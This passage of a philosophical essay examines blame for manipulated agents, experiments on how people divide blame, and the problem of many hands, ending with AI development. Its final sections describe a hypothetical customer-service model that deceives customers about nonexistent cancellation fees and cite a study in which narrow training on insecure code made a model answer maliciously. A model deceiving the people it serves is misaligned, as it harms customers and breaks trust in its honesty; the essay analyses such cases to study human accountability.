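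Sally's case is different, because she considered George's life and decided that it didn't count against killing him. Talbert discusses an earlier version in which her name is Beth. A dean has brainwashers turn Beth into a copy of Ann, a very productive philosopher, and Talbert supposes that Beth then deliberately injures Ann to hold back her research. He argues that if Beth is not to blame, Ann has to regard her own injury as an accident or an attack by a wild animal, when a calm and reflective person chose to hurt her. He admits that the dean seriously wronged Beth, and that a stroke with the same effects would not have wronged her, but he thinks this affects how we judge the dean, not whether Beth is to blame.

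The argument is strongest from the victim's point of view. Ann has good reason to resent what Beth did, wherever Beth's contempt came from. The dispute is over whether Beth also deserves blame. McKenna suggests in *On manipulated agents and history sensitive compatibilism* (2021) that people who share Frankfurt's position may have a different conception of responsibility from Mele's. If so, some of the disagreement is over what "responsible" means.

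Talbert also finds it implausible that Beth could live for ten years after the change without ever deserving praise or blame. If she becomes responsible at some point, something must have changed by then, and he can't see what. She already has an adult's mind, and any later review of her values would still rely on the ones the brainwashers gave her. But children also begin with values they didn't choose and judge those values by others they didn't choose, and in time they become responsible. By then they have spent years acting on their values, seeing the results and hearing what other people think, whereas Sally had only one morning to do so.

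Talbert's other argument concerns Chuck, who chose to become more cruel. Only someone already attracted to cruelty would make that choice, so if Chuck must have made his own values to be responsible, we have to ask how he got the values that made the choice attractive. The inquiry can't go on forever, and Talbert thinks there is no principled place to stop. This is a strong objection to theories that require responsible agents to have created their own characters. It is weaker against Mele's condition, which excuses people to whom something specific happened and doesn't require everyone else to have made themselves. Talbert could still ask why a sudden change should excuse an agent when a slow one beyond the agent's control does not.

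Some philosophers accept that Sally is innocent but treat good deeds differently, because they think responsibility requires the ability to do the right thing for the right reasons. Sally lacks this ability while she has Chuck's values, so she isn't to blame. Chuck has the ability on the day he has Sally's values, so Dana Nelkin holds that he deserves praise for his charity. Mele denies that he does. But the unaltered Chuck may lack the ability too. If so, those who think responsibility requires it would have to blame him for Don's death because of what he did earlier, when he still felt guilt and chose to get rid of it.

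### Less blame instead of none

Patrick Todd thinks that critics of compatibilism have made their task too hard by trying to show that a manipulated agent deserves no blame. He asks us to imagine seeing Plum kill White and rating how much blame he deserves out of ten. Suppose the answer is seven. We then learn that neuroscientists programmed him from the beginning of his life, as in Pereboom's second case, and some of us lower the rating to four. Todd argues that even this smaller change is enough to refute compatibilism:

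1. If the programming reduces Plum's blame, determinism would reduce everyone's.
2. If determinism reduces everyone's blame, compatibilism is false.
3. The programming does reduce Plum's blame.

Compatibilists might deny the second premise, since reduced blame is still blame. Todd replies that they would have to name something about determinism that reduces blame without removing it. They can't say that our characters come partly from factors beyond our control, because in a deterministic universe they come entirely from such factors. He argues that if partial dependence reduces blame, complete dependence should eliminate it.

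In *A maneuver around the modified manipulation argument*, Hannah Tierney denied that this threatens compatibilism. According to Andrew Khoury's *Manipulation and mitigation*, she replies that a compatibilist can admit that manipulation reduces responsibility. Tierney thinks that degrees of responsibility even give the compatibilist a better answer to the original argument. Someone who feels uneasy about blaming Plum as much as other murderers no longer has to conclude that he is blameless.

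The idea that blame comes in degrees also fits how people react to real wrongdoers. Talbert mentions Gary Watson's discussion of Robert Alton Harris, a convicted murderer who was abused as a child. Learning about the abuse makes it hard to feel simple anger towards him, but few readers conclude that he did nothing blameworthy.

Todd can still ask what reduces the blame. Montminy and Tinney answer in *Manipulation and Degrees of Blameworthiness* (2018) that Plum is blameworthy when the neuroscientists press the button, but less so than an ordinary murderer, because it is harder for him to do the right thing. They measure the difficulty by asking in how many similar situations he would hold back from killing someone when he could gain by it. After the button is pressed, he would hold back in relatively few. An ordinary person in a deterministic universe would hold back in many more, so manipulation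 can reduce Plum's blame without determinism reducing everyone's.

The same explanation fits Sally, who would rarely have spared George once she had her new values. It also fits Natalie, and the blame that either of them loses need not pass to anyone else. Chuck wouldn't have spared Don either, but most people don't want to reduce his blame. The most likely reason to treat him differently is that he deliberately made mercy hard for himself. Like a drunk driver who chose to drink, he can't plead an inability he brought on himself. So an account based on difficulty also has to consider the past, but only to determine whether the agent is responsible for the difficulty.

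McKenna once argued instead, in 2004, that victims like Sally are as responsible for what they do afterwards as someone who always had such a character, but are responsible for fewer things, because they aren't responsible for their characters. On that view, Sally and Chuck are equally to blame for the killings, and Chuck is also to blame for making himself into a killer. But if difficulty reduces blame, Sally is less to blame than Chuck for the killing itself. Suppose her blame is 0.4 on a scale where his is 1. Natalie's is then also 0.4, and the blame of psychologists who altered Sally to get George killed can still be 1.

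## What experiments show about how people assign blame

Todd made up his ratings of Plum's blame to illustrate an argument, but psychologists have collected real ratings of this kind from thousands of people. These ratings can't settle how much blame Sally deserves, since most people could be wrong about her. But philosophers on all sides rely on their reactions to cases, so it matters whether other people react the same way and what causes the reactions.

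### The pill in the coffee

Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, ran seven online experiments, each with 480 people in the United States. In one of their six stories, a tourist at the top of a skyscraper wants a man named Cedric dead. Cedric is having breakfast outside a bistro, and the tourist drops a pill into the coffee of a businessman sitting opposite him. The drug makes the businessman desperate to kill someone, so he deliberately jumps up and knocks the table over. Cedric falls backwards, hits his head and dies, as the tourist planned.

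In a comparison version, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman decides he would rather kill someone than be scalded. Other versions replace the businessman with a startled dog. Each participant read one version of one story. They rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) whether each party caused the death, exercised free will in bringing it about, was morally responsible for it and deserved blame for it. The four ratings rose and fell together, so Murray and Lombrozo averaged them into one score for each party.

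Across the six stories, the businessman and his counterparts scored 5.74 when an animal or object set them off and 3.52 when a manipulator did. For deserved blame alone, the figures were 5.55 and 3.38. The scale's midpoint is 4, so on average people blamed the businessman in the pigeon version and leaned towards not blaming him in the pill version.

The tourist differs from the pigeon in many ways, so the other six experiments added the differences one at a time. The table gives the businessman's average score with and without each addition.

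| Experiment | What the tourist has in addition | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | He is a human being, though he acts by accident | 2.77 | 2.75 |
| 3 | He acts on purpose, without foreseeing any effects | 3.96 | 3.63 |
| 4 | He foresees what the businessman will do | 3.92 | 4.20 |
| 5 | He intends the businessman's act, but not the death | 5.83 | 5.47 |
| 6 | He intends the death as well | 5.44 | 4.87 |
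| 7 | He brings it about by bypassing | 5.42 | 3.63 |

The early scores are low because the businessman doesn't intend the death until experiment 5. The differences were statistically significant in experiments 5 to 7 but not in experiments 2 to 4, although the one in experiment 3 came close. So people blame the businessman a little less if the tourist meant him to act or meant Cedric to die, and much less if the tourist used the drug. In experiment 7 the tourist plans the killing in both versions. In the version without the drug, he drops a nut because he knows that the businessman would rather kill Cedric than be scalded, and he leaves the businessman to draw that conclusion for himself.

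This result favours bypassing theories of excuse such as Mele's, and Murray and Lombrozo think it also weakens Pereboom's argument that manipulation doesn't differ in any relevant way from ordinary determinism. When the businessman intended the death, his score fell below the midpoint only if the tourist bypassed his judgement, and determinism by itself doesn't bypass anyone's judgement. Pereboom could reply that people may be wrong about which differences are relevant.

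The businessman is not quite like Sally, however, because a drug that makes someone desperate to kill suggests a man who has lost control of himself, like the drugged attacker in Kaiserman's example. Murray and Lombrozo observe that a manipulator usually has to make an implanted desire strong enough to overpower the victim's other desires. Sally had no such struggle, because the desire fitted everything she now valued, so people might well blame her more than they blame the businessman. In every experiment that involved bypassing, a person also did it on purpose. None of the experiments included a pigeon dropping the pill, which would be the case most like Natalie's.

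### Blame that falls on both sides

If people treated blame as a fixed total, the tourist's score should rise by as much as the businessman's falls. In experiment 7, the drug lowered the businessman's score by 1.79 but raised the tourist's by only 0.60, from 5.90 to 6.50. This isn't decisive, because the scale stops at 7 and the tourist's score could rise by at most 1.10. Participants also rated how strongly they agreed that each person deserved blame, which is different from dividing the blame between them. Someone who assigned 80 per cent of the blame to the tourist and 20 per cent to the businessman could still agree strongly that both deserved some.

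Murray and Lombrozo found better evidence of something like dilution in the tourist's scores. In experiment 5, the tourist drops the nut to fluster the businessman and has no idea that anyone will die. People held him less responsible when the businessman intended Cedric's death (4.95) than when the businessman merely foresaw it (5.43). The tourist's act and state of mind are the same in both versions, and the businessman's intention can't have influenced what the tourist did earlier.

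In experiments 2 to 6, this effect was about as large as the tourist's effect on the businessman. Only the experiments with the drug showed a significantly larger effect in one direction. The apparent excuse for manipulated people may therefore partly reflect a general tendency to rate each party lower when another party intends the same result. Even the pigeon and its counterparts scored lower when the next party was a murderer (2.60) than when it was a dog or another mindless cause (3.34). People can hardly have thought that a pigeon was passing on guilt, so they may be discounting causes rather than dividing blame.

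Murray and Lombrozo explain both effects by how robustly an outcome depends on each party, much as Deery and Nahmias do to identify the source of an act. If a hockey player deliberately deflects a teammate's shot into the net, the goal depends less on the teammate. If a mob boss hires a killer, the killing depends partly on whether the killer obeys. This may accurately describe how people think, but it doesn't answer Blomberg's argument that someone who foresees and intends a death is no less to blame because his plan could easily have failed.

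### A famine made on purpose

Phillips and Shaw, in *Manipulating morality*, tested more directly whether the total amount of blame is fixed. In their main story, the government of a small country destroys farm machinery and sets fire to food stores. Hungry industrial workers then hear that a village has food, raid it and kill innocent people. The government causes the shortage by accident in one version and on purpose, to start a secret war, in the other. In both versions the workers are equally hungry and know nothing of the government's plans.

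In a study of 78 participants, the workers' average blame rating was 5.32 when the shortage was an accident and 4.35 when the government had planned the attack, while the government's rating rose from 5.05 to 6.27. The two ratings sum to 10.37 in the first case and 10.62 in the second, which looks very much like a fixed total. Phillips and Shaw call the idea that total blame is fixed the conservation of moral responsibility, and their later studies partly tested whether it explained the effect.

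In a second study, 334 people read that the government had planned for the workers to attack a village called Shaki. Half then read that the workers attacked Shaki, and half that they attacked Nobi, a village on the opposite side of the country. The workers got less blame for attacking Shaki than for attacking Nobi (3.89 against 4.27), but the government got almost the same blame in both cases (6.05 and 6.01).

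The difference is small, but it bears on De Marco and Cyr's objection that Waller's theory reduces Sally's blame for George's death and not for Henry's. Participants drew the same kind of distinction between Shaki and Nobi, so ordinary opinion gives Waller some support, though the workers kept their own values and Sally didn't. The difference also goes against Kaiserman's Individualism, unless being part of someone's plan counts as a relation between the workers and the attack.

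Phillips and Shaw then asked why the plan matters. In a study with 123 people, participants agreed more strongly that the government had caused or made the workers attack when it intended the attack (5.02) than when it did not (3.98). This difference statistically accounted for part of the drop in the workers' blame. Two further studies, with 189 and 405 people, used four different stories to test whether people blamed the person who did the harm less because the third party had behaved worse or because it had made that person do it. People rated the third party's behavior as far worse when it acted on purpose (6.33 against 3.38 on a combined scale in the smaller study), but these ratings didn't explain the drop in blame. Ratings of whether the third party had made the person do it explained a large part of the drop.

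In a last study, with 300 people, blame for the workers who did the harm fell from 5.15 to 4.20 when someone had planned it, and agreement that a third party had made them do it rose from 3.51 to 5.27. People thought the situation had pushed the workers equally hard in both versions, which ruled out the possibility that they simply imagined a worse famine when the government had planned it. They seem to have seen the workers as controlled from a distance, although nobody was in contact with them.

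These analyses show which ratings go together but not what causes what. Someone who already felt lenient towards the workers might agree more readily that the government made them do it. Phillips and Shaw checked for this in the study with 123 people, and the effect in that direction narrowly missed significance. The Shaki and Nobi comparison is stronger evidence against conservation because it doesn't depend on the analysis of ratings. The basic effect also seems fairly secure, since it recurred in each of Phillips and Shaw's studies and Murray and Lombrozo found it independently with different stories.

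In some cases, one party's wrongdoing doesn't reduce the blame another receives. Phillips and Shaw describe a 2008 study by Lagnado and Channon in which a woman gives her sick husband an overdose and calls an ambulance, but the ambulance centre ignores the call. People blamed the centre no less when the wife had meant to kill him than when the overdose was an accident. If blame were a fixed total, the centre should have received less when the wife meant to kill. Phillips and Shaw explain the difference by the fact that the wife, unlike the government, didn't intend what the other party did.

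In studies that Phillips and Shaw review, participants also blamed someone less for selfishness if she used an intermediary, even when she knew what the intermediary would do and chose him for that reason. This conflicts with Blomberg's claim that Stringer deserves the same blame whether he shoots Mouzone or gets Omar to do it. People blame intermediaries too. According to *Allocating moral responsibility to multiple agents* (2020), people may hold the person who carries out someone else's decision responsible because that person directly causes the result and has to think about where, when and how to achieve it.

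### Wrongs done together

Manipulation always combines several things that might affect blame, so experiments on people who do wrong together give a simpler test of dilution. In *Diffusion of punishment in collective norm violations* (2022), Keshmirian, Hemmatian and colleagues asked 1,002 people how much punishment a character deserved, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (a lot). In one story, Stacey realizes that a climbing harness is faulty, straps her friend Kate into it and asks her to go first, and Kate falls to her death. Half the participants read stories like this one, with a lone wrongdoer, and the other half read the same stories with three people acting together.

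Participants assigned less punishment to each member of a group that killed someone than to a lone killer, whether the death was intentional or accidental. For intentional killings, the data were about 500 times as likely if acting in a group affected punishment as if it didn't. When the wrongdoers tried to kill and failed, acting in a group made no difference to punishment, and the data were about 20 times as likely if there was no effect as if there was one.

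If people divided blame itself, they should have divided it for failed attempts too, because three would-be murderers are surely to blame for something. They seem to have divided responsibility for the death but not each person's malice. A second experiment, with 752 people, also suggests this. It compared harms such as breaking someone's leg with acts that have no obvious victim, such as masturbating over a dead singer's grave. Being in a group reduced punishment much less for the acts without a victim, and a further experiment with 479 people confirmed this.

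An earlier study of court records found that judges gave lone offenders harsher sentences than group offenders for the same crime, but a follow-up experiment with invented robberies found no difference. Keshmirian and colleagues suggest that they found the effect in their own stories because most of the outcomes were as serious as death.

Lower ratings for each member of a group don't show that people divide a fixed total of blame. If people did divide it, they would think three killers together deserve no more punishment than one killer alone. A scale running from "not at all" to "a lot" can't measure this, because nobody knows whether a 6 is twice a 3. Percentages can be added, but the results depend heavily on the instructions. Forsyth, Zyzniewski and Giammanco, in *Responsibility Diffusion in Cooperative Collectives*, asked group members to apportion responsibility for a joint outcome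 among themselves. Asking people to apportion something implies that there is a whole to divide, and people whose answers must sum to 100 will produce a fixed total whatever they believe. A fairer method would let them give each person any percentage and then check whether the sum exceeds 100.

In *A Difference-Making Framework for Intuitive Judgments of Responsibility*, the psychologists Lagnado and Gerstenberg present a theory of how people judge responsibility that doesn't require it to add up to a fixed total. They begin with a council election in Kentucky in which two candidates tied on 669 votes each. Katie McDonald, the wife of one candidate, hadn't voted because she had been working nights and her husband told her not to bother. According to the theory, people consider how close someone came to making the difference, which Lagnado and Gerstenberg measure with Chockler and Halpern's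 formula. Katie and everyone who voted each score 1, so the scores add up to well over a thousand.

People also consider how much seemed to depend on the person beforehand, which Lagnado and Gerstenberg call criticality. Suppose Sarah and Jim are voting on a bill, and Sarah thinks Jim is as likely to vote for it as against it. If the bill needs both votes, hers matters only if he votes for it. If it needs only one, hers matters only if he votes against it. Her vote has a 1/2 chance of making the difference in each case, but she seems more critical when the bill needs both votes, so criticality can't simply be that chance.

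Lagnado and Gerstenberg also distinguish responsibility for an outcome from the final judgement of blame. If Katie had missed the vote to see a lover, we would blame her more, but she would be no more responsible for the tie. Averaging ratings of causation, free will and blame, as Murray and Lombrozo did, can hide this difference.

People make trade-offs in related judgements. Waytz and Young (2011) found that the more people think of a group as having a mind of its own, the less they attribute individual minds to its members. People also hold such groups more responsible for their collective actions. But people who attribute less of a mind to the members don't necessarily blame them less, and Waytz and Young's groups contained no manipulator.

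### The debunking argument

Sartorio and Kaiserman have suggested that a dilution effect makes altered agents look more innocent than they are. On their account, when we see how much blame the psychologists deserve, we lower our estimate of Sally's, as if the total were fixed. If there is no fixed total, this is a mistake, and our feeling that Sally is innocent is poor evidence that she has an excuse. The argument removes a reason for thinking that she isn't to blame, but it doesn't show that she is.

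If most people turned out to treat blame as a fixed total, a defender of the divided view could say that this is what people mean by blame, and Zimmerman could say that the mistake he described is widespread. The finding would weaken the excuse view most, because that view depends heavily on our reaction to Sally, which would then partly reflect how much we blame her manipulator.

The experiments only partly support the argument. They suggest that blame is diluted, both in groups that kill and for the tourist, who got lower scores when a murderer came after him. But this effect looks too small to explain most of the businessman's apparent innocence. In experiments 5 and 6, the businessman's intention lowered the tourist's score by about 0.6 at most, while the drug lowered the businessman's score by 1.79. The attacks on Shaki and Nobi show that people can blame a manipulated person less without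 changing how much they blame the manipulator.

Leniency also has other explanations. Martin and Cushman (2016) found that, among people who accidentally caused harm while trying to do the right thing, participants punished those who had chosen the action more than those who were forced into it. Neither group meant any harm, so the difference suggests that control affects punishment. Murray and Lombrozo also discuss a study by Chandra Sripada, who suggested that people excuse a manipulated killer partly because the killing doesn't reflect the kind of person he really is. Both explanations would apply to Sally whether or not anyone else was to blame.

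The cases of Mele's mad Diana and Natalie's storm answer the debunking argument without experiments, because neither Diana nor the storm can be guilty of anything. But the Diana case works only if readers actually see her as blameless, and a goddess who plans a murder thirty years ahead may seem sinister even to readers who accept that she is mad.

A 2013 study by Adam Feltz comes close to testing Natalie's case. According to Murray and Lombrozo, Feltz gave participants versions of Pereboom's cases and found that intentional manipulation by an agent lowered ratings of responsibility significantly more than manipulation by a brain tumour did. The average rating fell below the midpoint only when someone directly and intentionally manipulated the killer. Both the dilution argument and Waller's theory predict that a tumour would have the weaker effect, the first because a tumour can't be guilty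 and the second because it can't plan.

### What a clean test would need

A clean test would compare three versions of Sally's story. In the first, sane psychologists alter her to get George killed. In the second, the psychologists have the same plan and power over her but are too deranged to be responsible. In the third, a storm changes her in the same way. Her old values, the completeness of the change, her deliberation and the murder would be the same in all three.

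The table gives the blame that people would assign to Sally if they reasoned in each of three ways.

| Version | Fixed total of blame | Excuse from bypassing | Excuse from another's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sane psychologists | Low | Low | Low |
| Deranged psychologists | High | Low | Low |
| Storm | High | Low | High |

The comparison between sane and deranged psychologists matters most for the debunking argument, because only their guilt differs. If Sally's blame rating rose when they were deranged, the size of the rise would show how much dilution contributed. The test couldn't distinguish bypassing from the weaker divided view on which a storm can have a causal share, since on either view Sally is equally to blame in every version.

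Some participants should rate only Sally, because asking about the psychologists right afterward invites people to compare them with her. The scale should extend high enough that ratings don't bunch at the maximum, and a lone killer like Chuck could serve as a reference point. Participants should rate blame separately from causation and free will.

None of the experiments described here meets all these conditions. The Shaki and Nobi study comes closest, because the manipulator's plan, actions and blame were the same in both versions. But its manipulator was always guilty, and its workers never had their values changed. Murray and Lombrozo changed the motives of the person in the middle but did not include a manipulator who planned a death without being responsible for it. Feltz removed the manipulator's guilt and plan at the same time.

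The same design would work with an AI model in place of Sally and a company that retrained it in place of the psychologists. Murray and Lombrozo included robots among their non-human causes, but only as mindless links in a chain, like the pigeon, so those ratings can't show how people would blame a model that seems to have its own values, or whether blaming it would reduce the blame they give its developer.

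## Many contributors and the problem of many hands

The arithmetic about Sally mostly treats the psychologists as one party, but members of a real team do different jobs and know different amounts. One psychologist might choose the target, another program the machine, and a third only book the room. In a government department or a large company, hundreds of people may contribute to a harmful decision, and most of them never meet.

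The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty the problem of many hands. Thompson (1980) observed that because many officials contribute in many ways to what a government does, it is hard "even in principle" to tell who is morally responsible for the results. He thought that the usual responses, blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the organization as a whole, both distort the idea of responsibility. He preferred to ask whether each official helped to cause the outcome and whether she acted from ignorance or compulsion.

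Later writers define the problem more narrowly. van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues (2011), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, describe it as a gap in the distribution of responsibility. A later book by van de Poel and others, quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, says the problem arises when we can reasonably hold a group responsible for an outcome but not any of its members.

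Thompson's wording covers two situations that need different answers. When a million people knowingly bury a man in sand, one grain each, the only question is whether their number dilutes each person's blame. TU Delft's *The Problem of Many Hands*, a course page for engineers, describes a case in which the actions of four people together lead to a cleaner's death, because a promising new material turns out to cause cancer when it touches washing powder. If none of the four could have foreseen the reaction, their number hardly matters, because each would have the same excuse after doing all the work alone.

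Suppose a hundred people contribute to a death. On the duplicated view, all of them can be fully to blame, so adding people doesn't by itself reduce anyone's blame. But they can also all be blameless, and the view doesn't specify when they are. The strict divided view has the opposite problem. If the cleaner's death was a wrong, the four people must share all the blame for it, however little they knew.

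### Ten men and one victim

In *From Individual to Collective Responsibility* (2019), the philosopher Kirk Ludwig argues that sharing blame doesn't dilute it at all. He imagines ten men who beat a man to death by agreement. Each lands the same number of equally hard blows, and the victim would have survived if any one of them had held back. If we divided the blame by causal contribution, each man would be to blame for a tenth of a death. Ludwig finds this unacceptable because nobody would be to blame for the whole death, even though each man intended it and brought it about with the others.

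He rejects two quick explanations of why each man is fully to blame. The first is that people would otherwise commit murder in groups to escape blame. That may be a reason to treat each man as fully guilty, but it doesn't show that he is. The second is that a death can't be divided. But even with money, which can be divided, it still seems wrong to hold each of ten thieves who steal $100 million from a mint responsible for only a tenth of the theft.

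Ludwig's own explanation is based on what the men intend. Each gang member intends to contribute to a plan by which the group kills the victim, and a lone killer intends to carry out a plan by which he kills the victim. Both intentions succeed only if the victim dies. The gang member also relies on nine other men, but Ludwig, like Zimmerman, sees no moral difference between relying on other people and relying on conditions such as a working gun.

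The blows need not be equal, or even necessary. Suppose ten men suffocate someone by standing on his chest, when four would have been enough. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died even without him, but if that excused him, it would excuse all ten. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, makes the same objection to officials who argue that someone else would have done what they did. Ludwig adds that each man's weight was part of the force that killed the victim.

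Ludwig extends the argument to harm that people foresee without intending it. In one example, an aquarium pays a dollar for every bucket of water people pour into a tank. Ten people who aren't working together notice that a toddler has fallen in. They don't want to hurt him, but they realize that their buckets will together drown him, and they keep pouring. Ludwig holds each of them as much to blame as someone who filled the tank alone.

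He makes an exception for harms that are only sums of smaller harms. If an armored car overturns and twenty bystanders each grab $1,000, each is to blame for taking $1,000, not the whole $20,000. If they had planned the theft together, each would be to blame for all of it.

### The guilt of a large crowd

Ludwig's conclusion seems to make each member of a huge crowd as guilty as a lone killer. He accepts that it applies to global warming, so everyone in a rich country who contributes to warming could be fully to blame for its consequences. He admits that this "may seem incredible", but answers that people have many other obligations to balance, and that the most effective thing they can do is press governments to act. This advice is useful, but it doesn't make it any easier to believe that those who ignore it are fully to blame.

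A better reply is that the members of a real crowd differ in what they intend and foresee. Of the million people with grains of sand, some might hate the man in the pit. Others might think the sand is part of a harmless ceremony, expect someone to dig him out in time, or fear what the rest will do if they refuse. These differences would affect their blame in the same way if there were only two of them. Large groups often contain many people who know little, which may be why we associate large numbers with less blame. If all million wanted the man dead and knew their grains would help kill him, it would be less strange to call them all murderers.

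This reply works better for intended harm than for foreseen harm. Any one of the ten people at the aquarium could presumably have lifted the child out of the tank, which may be why each seems fully to blame, whereas no driver can prevent climate change by not driving. The comparison would be fairer if the child were behind locked glass, where no one person could save him, and the other nine were certain to keep pouring. The tenth person would still do something terrible by pouring for a dollar, but it is much less obvious that she would be as guilty as someone who drowns a child alone.

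People who neither plan together nor know about each other can also be jointly implicated in a death. In an example from *Being implicated*, an earthquake traps a man under a beam that takes two people to move, and three passers-by separately hear his cries and ignore them. It seems fitting to be angry with all three about his death, yet we can't say of any one of them that he died because she didn't care. Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each a degree of responsibility of 1/2, since one other person's help would have made hers decisive, so each may be less than fully responsible.

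If several psychologists planned together to have George killed, each of them can therefore be as much to blame as a lone manipulator. Someone who only booked the room and had no reason to suspect anything need not be to blame at all.

### The ferry

In March 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge with its bow doors open. Water poured onto the car deck, the ship capsized, and 193 people died. The crew member whose job was to close the doors was asleep, and the captain had no light on the bridge to show whether they were shut. An official inquiry found failures in monitoring, design and safety procedures, as well as several earlier incidents in which doors had stayed open.

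Prosecutors charged seven employees with manslaughter, but the case against them collapsed. It depended on whether the danger had been obvious to them. The company's poor internal communication helped the defence, because it left the prosecution unable to prove that the employees knew about the earlier incidents.

The philosopher Philip Pettit uses the disaster to argue that a company can be responsible for a harm when none of its members is. He thinks a company can form its own judgments, because its procedures can lead to a conclusion that no member holds. Suppose a company has three reviewers and releases a retrained AI model if, for each of three tests, a majority thinks the model passes.

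| Reviewer | Is it safe? | Is it honest? | Does it protect private data? | Does the reviewer favor release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each reviewer thinks the model fails one test and opposes its release. But a majority thinks it passes each test, so the model is released under the rule. Braham and van Hees report in *Voids or Fragmentation* that Pettit claims nobody in the group is responsible for the decision in cases like this. Braham and van Hees use the term "responsibility void" for an outcome that people produce together but for which none of them is responsible.

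The three reviewers may not be innocent, however. They knew the rule, could see what it would do, and may have had time to object. Whoever adopted the rule could also have foreseen that it might produce decisions everyone opposed.

Kaiserman makes a similar reply about the ferry. People can be responsible for a harm because of something they did earlier, as a drunk driver is. A doctor who skips compulsory training on a dangerous drug is responsible if she later harms a patient with it, even though by then she has no way of knowing better. Managers who never set up a proper system for reporting open doors may also be responsible for the deaths, even if, as a result, nobody told them about the danger. Kaiserman thinks that if a court can't take such earlier failures into account, the fault lies with the law.

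Tracing harm to earlier failures won't always identify anyone who is fully to blame. A manager who puts off a dull improvement to the paperwork is careless, but doesn't intend anyone to drown. Thompson thinks that even when we have blamed everyone as far as we can, the harm from such a disaster exceeds the sum of what the individuals did. This would mean that some blame is still unassigned only if the amount of blame had to match the size of the harm. Without a fixed total of blame, 193 deaths can result from the actions of a dozen people who each deserve moderate blame.

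Whether the company can be an additional guilty party is a separate dispute, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) gives both sides. In 1948, H. D. Lewis called collective responsibility "barbarous" and held that only individuals can be guilty. Later critics argue that a group has no mind and so cannot choose wrongly. Defenders point out that people do resent companies and nations, and that an organization can survive a complete change of members. The three passers-by have no such organization. *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* argues that in a random collection of people, each person may be responsible, but there is no further entity to blame.

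Ludwig denies that groups are agents and thinks that all of a group's blame must resolve into the blame of its members. Pettit's position has the advantage of letting people condemn the ferry company without first finding a guilty employee. But it gives the employees no excuse, since on the duplicated view the company's guilt does not reduce theirs. Kaiserman illustrates this with a terrorist who kills for an organization without knowing that it has just revoked his membership. If he were still a member, the organization might share responsibility for the death, but it is hard to see how this could affect his own responsibility.

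### Responsible for different things

An organization could try to adopt rules that never leave a void. Braham and van Hees prove that, under their conditions, any such rules must sometimes make people responsible for different features of the same outcome, unless one person can dictate every outcome. They call this fragmentation.

In their example, a committee has to hire Ben, Alice or Charlie. Ben and Alice work on the theory of voting, and Charlie is an economic statistician. The vote ends in a three-way tie, and the chair breaks it in favor of Ben. A member who voted for Alice contributed to the tie and so to the hiring of a voting theorist, which she could have made less likely by voting for Charlie. She is therefore responsible for the committee's hiring a voting theorist, but not for its hiring a man. The reverse is true of a member who voted for Charlie, and only the chair is responsible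 for the whole outcome.

If two people answer for different features of a decision, each can be fully responsible for her own feature even if neither seems to answer for the whole. This makes fragmentation easy to mistake for dilution. Thompson gives the related advice to describe outcomes as precisely as we describe the people involved. We may find nobody responsible for "the environmental harm" of an oil spill but still find the person who skipped the usual safety checks on the well.

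### Software and AI developers

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied Thompson's problem to computing. She counted many hands among four barriers to accountability, along with accepting bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and claiming ownership of software while disclaiming liability. She discussed the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, some of them fatal. The software contained errors, the manufacturer had left out hardware safeguards that earlier models had, and operators couldn't interpret the machine's error messages.

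Several companies, each with many people involved, often work on the same AI system. One company may train a model, another supply data, and a third retrain the model and sell it to customers. In 2023 David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus published interviews with 27 AI engineers, who often thought that the questions in ethical guidelines were outside their power or their job. They believed that some of these questions belonged to the previous or the next person in the chain. Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh argued in the same year that companies in such chains often can't see far beyond their immediate suppliers and customers.

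A single developer also divides the work of retraining a model into roles. Suppose a company retrains its customer service model to reduce cancellations, and the model begins to warn customers about cancellation fees that don't exist. The table shows what people in each role could probably foresee. In a small company, one person may have several roles.

| Role | What the person can foresee | What the person may not know |
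|---|---|---|
| Chooses the aims | A model trained to keep customers may mislead them | How the model behaves in actual conversations |
| Writes the training data | A particular example teaches a half-truth | How many other examples do the same |
| Runs the training | The training rewards fewer cancellations and ignores honesty | What most of the examples contain |
| Tests the model | The faults that the tests look for | Faults that nobody thought of testing for |
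| Approves the release | The risks in the test report, and any obvious omissions from it | Doubts that the staff kept to themselves |

Suppose first that the testers discover the lies and tell everyone, and the company releases the model anyway. Each person who knowingly helped release it can be fully to blame for the lies, however many of them there are and whether or not the model can be to blame too. An engineer can't excuse herself by saying a colleague would have finished the job. But someone who wrote a few honest examples months earlier, and had no way to stop the release, isn't to blame just because she belongs to the same company.

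Now suppose that nobody knows about the lies. The examples are honest, the testers check for rudeness and leaks of private data, and the model begins to invent fees only when customers are about to leave. The person who chose the aims may still be to blame. Thompson holds that an executive can be to blame for a subordinate's mistake she did not foresee if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. Training a model to prevent cancellations without checking its honesty makes such lies fairly likely.

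A gap is more plausible when the effect is new to everyone. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model to write insecure code without warning the user also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. A developer who had caused this by accident a year earlier would have had a good excuse, but developers who do it now have a weaker one because they should know about the result.

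In another version, a manager wants the model to lie and divides the work so that nobody else understands its purpose. The writers produce what looks like a training exercise, and the engineers never read it. Their ignorance excuses them if they had no reason to be suspicious. The manager meets all of Blomberg's conditions for full blame because she intended the lies and arranged for them to happen. She is also a manipulator, unlike an engineer who contributed to the change only by keeping the computers running.

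Ludwig notes that organizations often give one person authority over a decision, and that if she fails, the others can be blameless. He makes exceptions for people who carry out a decision they recognize as harmful, neglect their duty to oversee it, or assign roles irresponsibly. So having one person approve a release doesn't excuse a tester who hid a result, or a director who gave the job of approval to someone with no time to read the reports.

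Thompson proposes to prevent gaps by making particular people responsible for the design of the organization. They would look for structural faults and either correct them or recommend changes. If they neglected this, everyone would know whom to blame, even for a disaster with many contributors. He remarks that the solution requires more hands, though with clearer duties.

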